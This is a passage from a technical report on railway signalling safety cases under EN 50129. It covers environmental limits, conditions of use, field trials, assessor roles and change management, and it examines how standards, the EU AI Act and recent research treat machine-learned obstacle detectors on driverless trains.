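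EMSD found that neither the factory nor the site tests had fully covered conflicting routes with C in control. After the accident, simulators running the same software reproduced the collision. This is good evidence that simulating the same situation beforehand could have revealed the error, although someone would first have had to think of that situation.

TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, concluded that the management of requirements, safety and software development did not comply with EN 50128 or EN 50129. It found that the safety case and certificates for the exercise were unclear and impossible to trace, and that adding C had left a gap in the safety analysis.

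The independent safety assessor had been warning of problems since October 2018. In February and March 2019, it told MTR that it was not convinced the system fully met the recognised standards, and it pointed to safety anomalies found in the core software after certification. MTR postponed the start of passenger service by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor's remit was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, and did not include whether it was ready for tests with trains.

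MTR's panel argued that the assessor had neither identified a specific unsafe condition nor recommended stopping the exercises. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised EMSD, also found that nobody had told MTR to stop. But EMSD said that MTR should "avoid over-reliance on the contractor".

The panel's defence is accurate but sets too high a standard. An assessor can rarely name a hidden programming error in advance, and the supplier would correct any error the assessor did name. Doubts about the development process are often the only warning of a systematic fault. After the collision, MTR committed to extending the assessor's remit to the safety certification of train tests on the line.

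## Operating environment, conditions of use, field tests and acceptance

A fault analysis is valid only under certain environmental conditions. Its failure rates hold only up to some temperature, and two channels that fail independently on a test bench may fail together in an overheated cabinet. The supplier therefore states in the fourth section of the technical safety report which external influences the equipment can withstand, and shows that it stays safe under them.

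### Heat, vibration and electrical interference

In the 2016 draft of the 2018 edition, CENELEC uses "stress profile" to mean the degree and number of influences that a system can withstand while it does its job. For typical conditions, the 2026 edition refers to EN 50125-1 for equipment on trains and EN 50125-3 for signalling equipment. EN 50125-3 dates from 2003, so a supplier would be wise to check the temperatures in it against recent local records.

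Within the stated limits, the system must work correctly and stay safe when a part of it fails. Suppose the supplier of the invented junction interlocking specifies −25 °C to +70 °C inside the cabinet. Running the signal output at 70 °C for a week shows that it works in the heat, but not that the current monitor can still detect a shorted transistor, so engineers also have to create the short at that temperature and time the cut-off. They should repeat this fault test under vibration, which can open a cracked joint for a few milliseconds at a time.

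The pass mark differs from that for ordinary electronics. Under interference, a signal output may freeze and restart, as an office computer might, provided the signal stays at red throughout. It must not show a false proceed signal, even for half a second.

Electrical interference is a particular problem on railways because electric trains return their current through the rails, which some train detectors also use. If a new locomotive produces current at the detector's frequency, the detector may register it as its own signal and report an occupied section as clear. The supplier has to state how much interference current the detector can tolerate at each frequency. A different locomotive bought years later can still exceed that limit.

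The supplier has no evidence of safety outside the limits, and the safety case does not apply there. A fan can fail on a hot afternoon, so the supplier should expect the temperature to exceed the limit. It can test with a margin above the limit, add a sensor that turns the signals to red before the cabinet gets too hot, or require the railway to keep the cabinet cool. The last option costs the supplier the least but is the least certain to work.

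### Unauthorised access and cyberattack

Unauthorised access is also an external influence. CENELEC covers physical security and cybersecurity in one subclause of the 2026 edition. For detail on cybersecurity, it refers to the EN IEC 62443 series on industrial control systems and to CLC/TS 50701, a railway specification derived from that series. The safety case should identify the attacks that could cause a hazard, refer to the security evidence against each one and pass on any conditions attached to that evidence.

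The calculations for random faults do not apply to attacks, because an attack has no failure rate and an attacker can deliberately do the same thing to both channels. For example, someone with a maintenance password could load the same altered route table into both route logic computers, and their outputs would still match.

A security team may also want to install a patch within days, whereas the safety case covers a particular software version. European law does not yet settle how to combine rapid patching with such a safety case. According to *Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (Mayer-Buschmann, Spindler and colleagues, 2026), the next revision of the EU's technical specification for signalling, due between 2028 and 2030, will introduce cybersecurity requirements. Nobody has yet decided how that revision will use the industry's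 existing security documents.

### How a remaining hazard becomes a rule for the user

When a supplier can't remove a hazard by design, it can write a safety-related application condition (SRAC), a rule that users must follow for the safety case to hold. These rules make up the fifth section of the technical safety report.

*Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2022), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), explains who must identify the conditions of use for components of the European Train Control System (ETCS). The manufacturer must identify the risks that its equipment shares with neighbouring equipment and with people, and the conditions that control those risks. The applicant for approval of the complete subsystem must check that these conditions are complete, including those that arise only when components work together. The manufacturer must also specify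 checks for maintenance on other equipment that affects signalling. The EU rules give the example of changing the wheel diameter.

In an invented case of this kind, an on-board computer counts wheel turns and multiplies them by the circumference to get speed and distance. The workshop replaces worn 850 mm wheels with new 920 mm ones, but nobody updates the stored diameter. The train now travels 8% faster than the computer calculates. At a calculated 120 km/h it is doing 130 km/h, and it needs about 17% more distance to stop. The computer also places the train behind its true position, so braking starts late.

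The computer cannot measure its own wheels, so the supplier writes a condition, which then passes through three safety cases.

| Safety case | Who acts | What happens to the condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board computer (generic product) | Computer supplier | "The stored diameter shall not be smaller than the true diameter" | Passed on |
| Train type (generic application) | Train builder | Adds a radar that reveals speed errors above 3%, and a 3% margin in the braking calculation | Partly met, remainder passed on |
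| One operator's fleet (specific application) | Train operator | Workshop measures the wheels and enters the value, and a second person reads it back | Closed after an audit |

The 2026 edition includes an example template for recording such conditions. A usable record gives the reason for the rule, because a workshop manager who doesn't know the reason may drop the second reading to save time. To close the condition, the operator needs evidence that the instruction is in force, that staff have the training and tools to follow it, and that they do follow it. The train builder's radar adds a new condition, since someone has to keep it clean.

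A rule that people must follow can support a SIL 4 function but is seldom enough on its own, which is why the builder added the radar. Suppose each train gets new wheels once a year and the workshop forgets to enter the new value once in a thousand times. A wrong value then occurs at a rate of 1/8,760 × 1/1,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per train per hour. That is more than ten times the SIL 4 limit, even with a very careful workshop. If the radar misses one dangerous error in a hundred, the rate falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the limit.

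### Too many conditions

Conditions of use may each seem reasonable to the engineer who writes them, but they cause problems as they accumulate. A station's interlocking might inherit 60 conditions from the computer platform, 80 from the national application and 40 from the radio link, and the railway has to show that it meets all 180. Some will conflict. For example, one may require a cabinet to stay shut for cooling while another requires a daily inspection.

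Vague conditions are dangerous because anyone can claim to meet them. "Adequate cooling shall be provided" does not specify a temperature or who must provide the cooling. A precise condition can still be impractical. The calculation for the pair of route logic computers assumed a test roughly once a day. At an unstaffed station, a manual test at that interval would soon lapse, although the safety case would still depend on it.

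Suppliers have a reason to write too many conditions of use, because each one moves work and perhaps liability to the customer. One defence is to ask the future user to comment on each condition while the design can still change. An assessor can also ask what would happen if staff ignored a condition for a month. On the Cambrian lines, signallers made the check that the safety case relied on, but their screen showed false information. Someone therefore has to test whether following each condition controls the hazard.

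### Field tests under supervision

The last section of the technical safety report covers safety qualification tests, in which the system runs under real operating conditions before full acceptance. These tests come after validation, when the supplier should already have shown on test benches and in simulators that the system meets its requirements. They are meant to find problems that the benches and simulators could not reproduce, such as a radio gap in a cutting, a rusty rail that upsets train detection, or a screen that signallers misread when they are busy.

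The system therefore has to control real trains, or run alongside live operation, before the evidence is complete, so it needs provisional approval. The approval should specify the line and software version it covers, how long the trial lasts, what extra protection applies and what will stop the trial. At first, the new interlocking might run in shadow mode, receiving live data and recording its decisions while the old interlocking controls the signals. It could then control trains at night without passengers, and later trains carrying passengers, with extra staff watching.

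Shadow running is safe because the new system's outputs have no effect. This also means that drivers and signallers do not react to its decisions, so the trial cannot show what happens when they do. Trials in which the new system has real control need their own risk assessment. The Tsuen Wan Line collision happened during such a trial, which was outside the assessor's remit.

Field tests cannot prove a SIL 4 failure rate. Ten trains running day and night for a year produce fewer than 90,000 hours, while a SIL 4 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Some of the test hours may not count. If the supplier corrects a fault in month eight, the earlier results come from a different version, and someone must show which of them still apply.

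The tests can disprove a safety claim more easily than they can prove one. A single dangerous failure in a year would be almost incompatible with the claimed rate. Near misses and unexplained restarts also belong in the hazard log, each with an explanation. The explanation must cover more than the fault's failure to recur, because a systematic fault stays hidden until the conditions that trigger it return.

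### Relying on other safety cases

Few suppliers build everything themselves, and each related safety case must be checked before anyone relies on it. A certificate alone is not enough. The check must confirm that the version covered is the one installed, that the intended use falls within the original assumptions, that someone has taken responsibility for meeting the conditions of use, and that any points the earlier assessor left open do not affect the new application.

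Some parts have no such case. CENELEC calls anything that already exists and was not developed for the current project a "pre-existing item". The 2026 edition has separate requirements for complete pre-existing systems and for pre-existing equipment. CENELEC's *prEN 50129* (2024), the draft of that edition, lists the reuse of pre-existing systems among its significant changes, but the foreword to the published standard does not. A supplier who planned a reuse argument from the draft should check it against the final text.

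Like the 2003 edition, the 2018 edition of EN 50129 requires either that safety does not depend on bought-in equipment or that the equipment is dependable enough. A screen in a staff office might not affect safety, but it would if signallers used it to decide whether a track was clear.

Service history can support a claim that equipment is dependable if the earlier use was similar. Ten years in heated equipment rooms is little evidence that a power supply will be dependable in an unheated cabinet in northern Sweden. People must also have been able to notice failures. A million hours without a reported dangerous failure mean little if nobody recorded failures or if the dangerous output was never needed.

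Shared computers make these dependencies harder to manage. Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues, who work for railways, suppliers and consultancies, studied a platform that could run software from several suppliers up to SIL 4. At present, each system usually has its own computer, and responsibility is divided hierarchically. A shared platform belongs to several branches of that hierarchy, so several safety cases and certificates apply to the same machine. They call this "a major obstacle", particularly when different organisations own the documents.

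They propose keeping all safety functions in the suppliers' software, so that the platform can count as ordinary equipment with as few conditions as possible. They note that some products already separate the two. The approach seems sound for a processor that miscalculates, because the software's own checks can catch the error. It doesn't by itself prevent common cause failures. If an interlocking and the system meant to detect its errors run on the same platform, one fault could disable both, and each supplier might treat the other's system as independent in its safety case.

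### Acceptance in another country

Under CENELEC's definition, cross-acceptance makes a product acceptable to other authorities "without the necessity for further assessment". It covers only generic safety cases, so a foreign railway still has to account for its own track layout, climate, operating rules and trains. For example, a detector that worked well in Spain needs new evidence that it works in icy conditions.

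CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50506-1* (2007), a guide it has since withdrawn, made field testing and a compliance report part of the process. IEC lets each safety authority decide which matters to apply the international standard to, so two countries can both use the standard and still ask for different evidence.

### The assessor and the decision to accept

After sampling the evidence and witnessing tests, the independent assessor writes a report. It should include the exact version and scope assessed, the documents examined, the findings and how the supplier closed them, any remaining reservations, and the conditions that users must follow. A reader can then tell whether a favourable conclusion covers the intended use. A bare statement of compliance with EN 50129 is of little help to the next assessor.

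EU law is stricter about who may do this for ETCS. In its 2022 guide, ERA says that the assessment needs an accredited or officially recognised assessment body, and that an ordinary assessor under the CENELEC standards is not sufficient. Those standards require assessors to be competent and independent, but not to prove either to an outside organisation. An assessment body therefore cannot adopt an ordinary assessor's report without further checks, and the applicant may not force it to. The guide interprets rules from 2019, and the EU issued a new specification in 2023, so applicants need to check the current text.

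Accreditation makes reports easier to exchange between countries, but it covers broad fields such as signalling and safe integration. It does not show that the people assigned to a project understand a technology nobody has assessed before, so a client should ask about that separately.

ERA also says the assessor must look beyond safety in the narrow sense to reliability, availability and maintenance, because these affect safety when equipment failures force staff into degraded working. The assessment would therefore cover, for example, an interlocking that holds its signals at red for an hour every morning.

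The assessor gives a judgement, but others make the decision. CENELEC distinguishes *safety acceptance*, which the final user gives, from *safety approval*, which the responsible authority gives once the product meets conditions set in advance. According to O'Sullivan, the Irish regulator treats the safety case as only "one element" in forming its opinion, and the applicant must first arrange its own expert review for completeness and plausibility. If the assessor has reservations, the railway can limit the approval to a lower speed or a shorter period, or refuse it.

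### What a modification reopens

After acceptance, the question becomes how much of the case survives a change. Here are some invented changes to the on-board computer.

| Change | What needs a new look | What can probably stand |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker alters its production process | Hardware faults, heat and interference tests | Validation of the program's logic |
| A security patch to the operating system | Timing, interfaces, error detection, cybersecurity | Mechanical tests |
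| The operator moves the trains to a colder line | Environmental limits, braking assumptions | Most software evidence |
| The workshop drops the second reading of the wheel diameter | The closed condition and the hazard behind it | The computer's design evidence |

The last change is easy to miss because it alters no equipment. Under the rules quoted in ERA's guide, railways manage their own changes to ETCS through their safety management systems, whereas manufacturers must follow the EU's common risk management process. Ricardo's *Safety Management* describes EN 50129 as mandatory for changes that affect ETCS, but the quoted rules let a supplier use other standards if it shows that they are at least equivalent.

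Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues note that the platform's version and configuration are still part of the documented system, even where the safety argument barely depends on them. A routine platform update can therefore mean revisiting the documentation for software that has not changed. They consider updates that leave the interface to the railway software unchanged separately from those that alter it. This distinction is useful, but a patch that leaves the interface unchanged can still slow the computer enough to miss a deadline. Europe's Rail (2025), the EU's rail research partnership, is working on a process to make updates of safety-related modular systems faster and easier. Retraining a machine-learned component is also a modification, and its effects are harder to confine to one category of update.

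### Starting without service history

The conditions of use and the field tests are likely to be the most difficult of these demands for a system that no railway has used. Climate and vibration tests are much the same for new equipment as for old. But the conditions of use depend on how people will behave around equipment they have never worked with, and the supplier has no records of which rules staff will follow. The field trial provides the first such records, so it needs more time and closer supervision than a trial of a familiar interlocking.

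Related safety cases help with the ordinary parts of the system, such as a proven computer platform. Cross-acceptance offers little for a new part until one authority has accepted it. Europe's Rail plans a common hazard database, but it will draw on hazard lists already in use, which are unlikely to cover what is new about the system.

The assessor, too, has no accepted example to compare against, so it makes sense to agree on the necessary evidence before the supplier has spent most of the budget. Van Gulijk (2024) proposes building the safety case in four steps: an outline, a preliminary case, a validated case, and a case for operation and maintenance. In the outline, a supplier could set out its main claims and the evidence it intends to collect for each, and the assessor could object while the design is still cheap to change. The operation and maintenance step matters just as much, because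 a new system will probably need several corrections in its first years. The railway and the supplier should include the cost of assessing those corrections in the original contract, so that neither has a reason to add another rule for staff instead of correcting the system.

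## What the standards and European law say about machine learning

EN 50129 gives suppliers little help in deciding what evidence is enough for a machine-learned component at SIL 4. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, CENELEC lists no changes on machine learning and refers readers to EN 50716:2023 for software.

The software standard, EN 50716, advises against components that use machine learning at every SIL. Röhrig (2025), of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, describes this difficulty in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report on the research project safe.trAIn, which developed obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. Röhrig concluded that EN 50126, EN 50129 and the EU's regulation on risk assessment still apply unchanged to the functions of the whole train, even if some components use machine learning.

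### The entry in EN 50716

Table A.3 of EN 50716 grades 19 techniques for software architecture. Row 13, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", is graded "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. For Basic Integrity it has a dash, which means no advice for or against. The 2011 standard gave the same grade only to artificial intelligence that corrects faults, so the current entry is much broader.

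CENELEC explains the grade in Annex C.3, which is guidance. Engineers normally break system requirements down into smaller ones and check each step, but training skips these steps. The annex lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development can yet be relied on to solve:

- making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough;
- verifying the trained software, whose structure nobody can analyse;
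- validating that the network has learned the right function;
- dealing with small changes to an image that completely change the network's answer.

Researchers are working on all of this, but according to the annex, "generally-recognized good practice has yet to emerge".

Three other techniques in the table have the same grade, among them backward recovery, in which software returns to an earlier state after a fault. A supplier may still use any technique with this grade if it records its reasons in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or a document that the plan refers to. The assessor may then accept the choice but does not have to. The assessor would normally have to accept an approved combination of techniques, but none of those in Table A.3 includes machine learning.

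The European Commission has given EN 50716 a presumption of conformity, within its scope, with certain requirements of Regulation (EU) 2016/919, an EU specification for signalling. A supplier who departs from the standard will probably have to show compliance with those requirements in another way.

### What a justification would have to contain

EN 50716 has no template for the reasons a supplier must record. Röhrig says they must be specific to the application and traceable, and warns that row 13 is only part of the problem, because many other requirements for activities and documents would also go unmet. These are some of them:

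| Demand at SIL 4 | Grade | Difficulty with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Mandatory | Nobody can link a safety requirement to particular parameters |
| Modular approach | Mandatory | Training does not divide the behaviour into parts with separate tasks |
| Component design specification | Highly recommended | No document sets out beforehand how the network will recognise a person |
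| Formal proof or static analysis | Highly recommended; every approved combination for component testing includes one | Annex C.3 rules out static analysis of the trained structure |
| Test coverage of the code | Highly recommended | A few images may run every line of code and still try little of what the network has learned |

EN 50716 defines software to include data, so a supplier gains little by arguing that only the program is software and that the trained parameters are application data, like the track layout in an interlocking. The standard also sets requirements for application data, which at SIL 4 include mandatory functional tests and checklists. Formal proof that the data are correct is highly recommended. An engineer can't check a single network parameter the way they would check a track layout against the track, because there is nothing to compare the parameter with.

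A convincing justification would therefore need at least the following:

- a statement of what the network must do, and why a conventional program cannot do it;
- an answer to each of the four problems in Annex C.3, with evidence that it worked;
- a list of the other requirements that the network does not meet, with a replacement for each that achieves the same objective;
- evidence that the replacements are effective enough for the claimed SIL.

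The last item is the hardest. According to Röhrig, the technology is too immature for any general package of measures to suit a particular SIL, so each supplier has to prove that its own measures are effective.

Under Annex C.3, if the function has a SIL, both the program that implements the network and the algorithm that trains it must still meet the relevant requirements of EN 50716. CENELEC expects the same of the platform software that runs the trained network.

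### An amendment that keeps the advice

CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 in April 2026 and took comments until 26 June. Publication is planned for April 2027. CENELEC says in the foreword that the amendment brings no new technical requirements. SIST, the Slovenian standards institute, includes the foreword in its preview.

The draft mostly clears up confusion about tools. Under the new text, Table A.3 covers only the architecture of functions that run in the finished system and does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. A supplier could therefore use a language model to write interlocking code without having to justify a "not recommended" technique. The model would still count as a T3 tool, and engineers would have to verify the code like any other, which they can do because they can read it.

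The draft also covers cloud tools whose models change over time. Suppliers should consider recording the versions of the models and data, and keeping local copies in case the tool becomes unavailable.

The grade and the four problems stay the same, so nothing changes for a network that recognises obstacles from a moving train. The committee did drop a sentence from Annex C.3 saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were building machine learning into their products and processes.

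### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and obstacle detection

The most useful general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), on functional safety and AI. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

The report classifies each use in two ways. The usage level describes how much influence the AI has on safety:

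| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
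| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the two are kept separate |

The technology class describes how far engineers can verify the AI. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, no such methods are known.

Obstacle detection on a driverless train belongs at level A1, because nobody in the cab can correct a detection error before it affects braking. If the same detector only warned a driver who remained responsible, level C might fit, since drivers could come to rely on the warnings and watch the track less carefully.

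The class is harder to decide. A deep neural network is clearly not in class I. It is in class II only if the supplier can name methods that make up for what it cannot verify under the usual standards. A justification under EN 50716 has to meet the same demand. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, who worked on safe.trAIn at Siemens Mobility, note in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, parameters too complex to understand, analyse and verify are a major challenge. They conclude that developers should split the task into smaller parts, verify each separately and use conventional safety methods wherever possible. A single network that turns camera images directly into brake commands would probably be in class III at SIL 4. The case for class II is stronger if the design uses small, separately tested networks.

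ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody can claim compliance with it as they can with EN 50716. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It is meant for all industries, so railway committees would still have to decide how to use it at each SIL.

Meller and colleagues found more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents with possibly useful methods. For most, there was too little experience to recommend how to apply them at a given SIL. Röhrig suggests drawing on ISO/IEC TR 5469, VDE-AR-E 2842-61 (a German set of rules for autonomous systems), or an adapted version of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. Röhrig also points out that the acceptance criteria for driver assistance in cars, and the European aviation agency's guidance for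 its first two levels of machine learning, do not transfer directly to a system that completely replaces a train driver.

### Two German specifications

The safe.trAIn project produced two railway specifications, which VDE announced in April 2025 in *Putting safe AI on the rails*. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications so that manufacturers, operators and assessors use them consistently. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 describes how to specify an operational design domain (ODD).

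The ODD specification is probably more useful for a safety case. Suppose a supplier excludes "poor visibility" from the ODD. A tester cannot tell whether a misty morning counts, and the train has no threshold for slowing down. If the supplier requires a visual range of at least 300 metres, the tester can check that the test images cover that range, and the designers can add a sensor to measure visibility.

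Neither document settles how well a detector must perform or which tests would prove it. Both are DIN SPECs, which don't need the full consensus behind a German or European standard, although VDE calls them standards. Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), of the German standards institute DIN, state in *Safe.trAIn* that no concrete standards or established development processes exist yet for AI-based perception systems. They present the two specifications as a foundation for later ones.

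### How the AI Act reaches railway products

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Directive (EU) 2016/797, on the interoperability of the rail system, is listed in Section B of that annex, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws.

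The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force three days later. The law firm's comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new wording of Article 2(2), which determines what applies to Section B products:

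| Part of the Act | Subject | Effect on a railway supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classification as high-risk | Direct |
| Article 60a (new) | Tests in real conditions | Direct |
| Articles 102 to 112 | Mostly changes to other laws, including the railway directive | Direct, but Article 106 binds the Commission, not suppliers |
| Articles 57 to 59 | Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials | Only once railway law includes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
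| Chapter III, Section 2 | Requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy | Only through future railway rules |

Article 106 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to the railway directive. It requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts certain railway rules on AI safety components. These rules include the technical specifications for interoperability, which set the requirements for trains and signalling across the EU. "Take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, so a railway rule on human oversight of driverless trains could be quite different from the Act's own rule.

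An obstacle detector can therefore be high-risk under the Act even though its supplier does not yet have to meet the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The next revision of the signalling specification would be an obvious place to introduce those requirements, though an on-board detector might fall under the specifications for trains instead. The directive does not cover metros, so revising these specifications would not extend the requirements to them.

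The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex I products by 12 months, to August 2028. The delay matters more for products in Section A, because the Act's requirements apply to them directly. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so machine builders, like railway suppliers, will now wait for rules of their own.

The definition of a safety component has changed too. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation. A neural network that suggests energy-saving speeds would normally fall outside the definition, as long as its failure could not endanger anyone. An obstacle detector clearly falls within it, even if its supplier markets it as automation.

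Article 60a may help suppliers sooner than the rest. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and provides for testing AI in Section B products in real conditions. The tests must comply with railway law, but railway law may not prevent the article from applying where this is necessary to make the testing possible. A train that carries passengers still needs a safety case.

General standards for the Act's requirements are late as well. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. UNIFE (2025), the European rail supply industry association, asked the Commission to revise and simplify the AI Act and two other digital laws.

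### Should the standards wait for evidence?

The committee responsible for EN 50716 writes in the explanation of the draft amendment that it is difficult to adopt less restrictive provisions without mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical uses.

The rule on approved combinations supports this. If CENELEC approved one for machine learning before anyone knew which methods work, an assessor could no longer reject a badly chosen method that the supplier had applied correctly. Röhrig also found that, after more than three years of safe.trAIn, doubts remained about whether anyone could objectively check how effective generally applicable measures are. During that time, TÜV Rheinland learned of no significant progress elsewhere on safety-critical machine learning in railways.

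The argument against this advice is that it helps to prolong the lack of evidence behind it. Good practice develops through projects, but a supplier has little reason to spend years on one if the assessor may reject the result. Röhrig thinks EN 50716 has tended to strengthen the railway industry's reservations. The grade is the same from SIL 1 to SIL 4, so suppliers can't gain experience at an easier level first. The AI Act creates a similar problem. Trials in its sandboxes could help lawmakers write requirements for railway products, but the sandboxes open to those products only after railway law includes the requirements.

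The case for waiting is stronger at SIL 4. Suppliers can collect much of the evidence without anyone's life depending on a network, by running it in shadow mode or using it to assist a driver at Basic Integrity. The objection is more convincing at SIL 1 and SIL 2, where the tolerable failure rates are much higher and the industry could learn from a first project which methods work. CENELEC could keep the grade and add guidance on what a justification at those levels should contain. Suppliers would then know what to prepare, and assessors could still reject it.

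## Where a learned component fails the report's demands

*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses traceability, coverage and verification as three areas in which a trained network cannot provide the usual evidence. The three come from aviation, where *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compared neural networks with the software standard DO-178C. Like the railway standards, DO-178C assumes that one engineer writes the program and another can read it. A learned component causes trouble earlier, when someone has to write down what it should do.

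### A requirement that nobody can complete

A tester can't work out every expected result from the requirement "Detect a person on the track". It doesn't specify whether a child half hidden by a signal post counts, or a worker standing between two tracks. For an interlocking, engineers would add a rule for each case, but nobody can write a rule for every case that can appear in an image.

TU Chemnitz's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des WIR!-Projekts KI-bezogene Test- und Zulassungsmethoden (SRCC-KI)*, which covers work up to January 2022, examines what a learned component could supply at each phase of the railway standards. It describes a learned component's specification as a list of situations with the expected result for each, and reports that the researchers found no criteria for deciding when such a list is complete.

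The training data define the rest of the requirement, since every label records a decision about what counts as a person. In their final report on safe.trAIn, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues (2025), of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, describe a test of a person detector still in development. It found only 849 of the 4,995 people in a set of public railway images. Many of the people appeared tiny, and the images had not been collected for this kind of test. The analysts therefore had to decide which people the detector should have found. They assumed that it must not miss anyone 36 pixels tall but could miss people shorter than 30 pixels.

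That choice amounts to a choice of distance. A person of height H at distance d appears f × H / d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 3,000, someone 1.8 m tall is 36 pixels high at 150 m and 30 pixels high at 180 m. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 550 m to stop, and at that distance the person is only about 10 pixels high. A detector could therefore meet the 36-pixel limit and still not detect the person until 150 m, too late for the train to stop.

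Copying the driver's judgement doesn't complete the requirement either. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of a collision, found that their reasoning is hard to turn into rules and cannot be fully captured in training data. For example, a driver may infer that someone wearing a hood is less likely to notice the train, but an image of that person doesn't show why the hood matters.

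The usual remedy is to set requirements for the data. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) does this for the safe.trAIn train by breaking concerns such as inaccurate labels into goals and then into verifiable requirements. One might be that two people label each image independently and a third resolves any differences. This can prevent faults, since Weiß and colleagues traced some of their detector's false alarms to different styles of drawing boxes around people. But correct labels don't show that the images cover every relevant situation, or that the network has learned the right thing from them.

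### Traceability without readable parameters

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to lines of code and read them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map a neural network's parameters to particular functions in the same way.

For aviation, they treat the trained network as a low-level requirement from which programmers write the code. At Level D, one step above software with no effect on safety, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing links don't matter and the network can meet every objective that applies. This is a legitimate reading, but it works because Level D demands so little. In their follow-up on Level C, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), they state that problems such as traceability and coverage prevent approval under current standards, and turn to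 the architecture around the network for help.

Thomas and Conrad propose filling in the middle of the chain. Engineers would divide the ODD into small cells, called micro-ODDs, and give each cell its own requirement, training data and tests. Explanation methods would then identify the parts of the network that help meet each requirement.

The explanation step is the weakest. Weiß and colleagues compared several explanation methods for safe.trAIn. Grad-CAM produces a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the answer, but only for one image at a time. Another method derives readable rules from the network but does not scale well to complex networks. SHAP estimates how much each input feature contributed, using a simplified model that is itself hard to explain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that explanations produced after training are only representations of the model's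 reasoning, and consider them trustworthy only for models that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees.

If a heat map centres on a person's red jacket, the detector may depend on the jacket. But a map that covers the whole person doesn't prove that the detector would find the same person dressed in grey. Explanation methods are therefore useful for finding mistakes, but they cannot yet replace the link from a requirement to code.

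### Four cells for one requirement

This invented example shows what the cells can add. A supplier wants a detector to report any person on the track within 200 m and allows it to miss at most 1% of people in each cell. Each test image contains one person.

| Cell | Training images | Test images | People missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, standing | 40,000 | 8,000 | 16 (0.2%) | Passed |
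| Daylight, crouching or lying | 1,500 | 400 | 12 (3%) | Failed |
| Dusk, standing | 6,000 | 1,500 | 9 (0.6%) | Passed |
| Dusk, crouching or lying | 60 | 100 | 23 (23%) | Failed |
| All cells | 47,560 | 10,000 | 60 (0.6%) | |

If the results were not divided into cells, the detector would pass easily, because most of the images show people standing in daylight. The table also shows that the worst cell has only 60 training images, which may explain its poor result. An assessor can trace each requirement to its data, its test and the version of the network tested.

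The supplier could collect more images or narrow the ODD. It could exclude dusk if a light sensor slows the train in time, but not people lying down, because the railway can't control how people behave on the track.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) tried small cells on a simulated shunting locomotive in Munich. They split one movement into four cells and used cubes with edges of up to 3 m as obstacles. In 56 test runs, the software handled cubes smaller than about 2 m but had trouble with larger ones. In curves, its coarse map made obstacles on the neighbouring track appear to be in the locomotive's path, so it stopped unnecessarily.

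Few testers would have expected the large obstacles to be the difficult ones, so this is a good argument for systematic testing. However, the obstacle detector was conventional software that grouped laser measurements into objects, so Schäfer and Cichon could trace the faults to the grouping parameters and the map. With a neural network, the same tests could have revealed the weakness but not its cause.

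The number of cells also grows quickly. Ten features with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) accepts that full coverage is not feasible and distributes testing according to the risk in each cell. This is sensible, but it relies on engineers knowing which features matter. If the detector fails on people with umbrellas and no cell is defined by umbrellas, the failures are spread thinly over many cells that pass.

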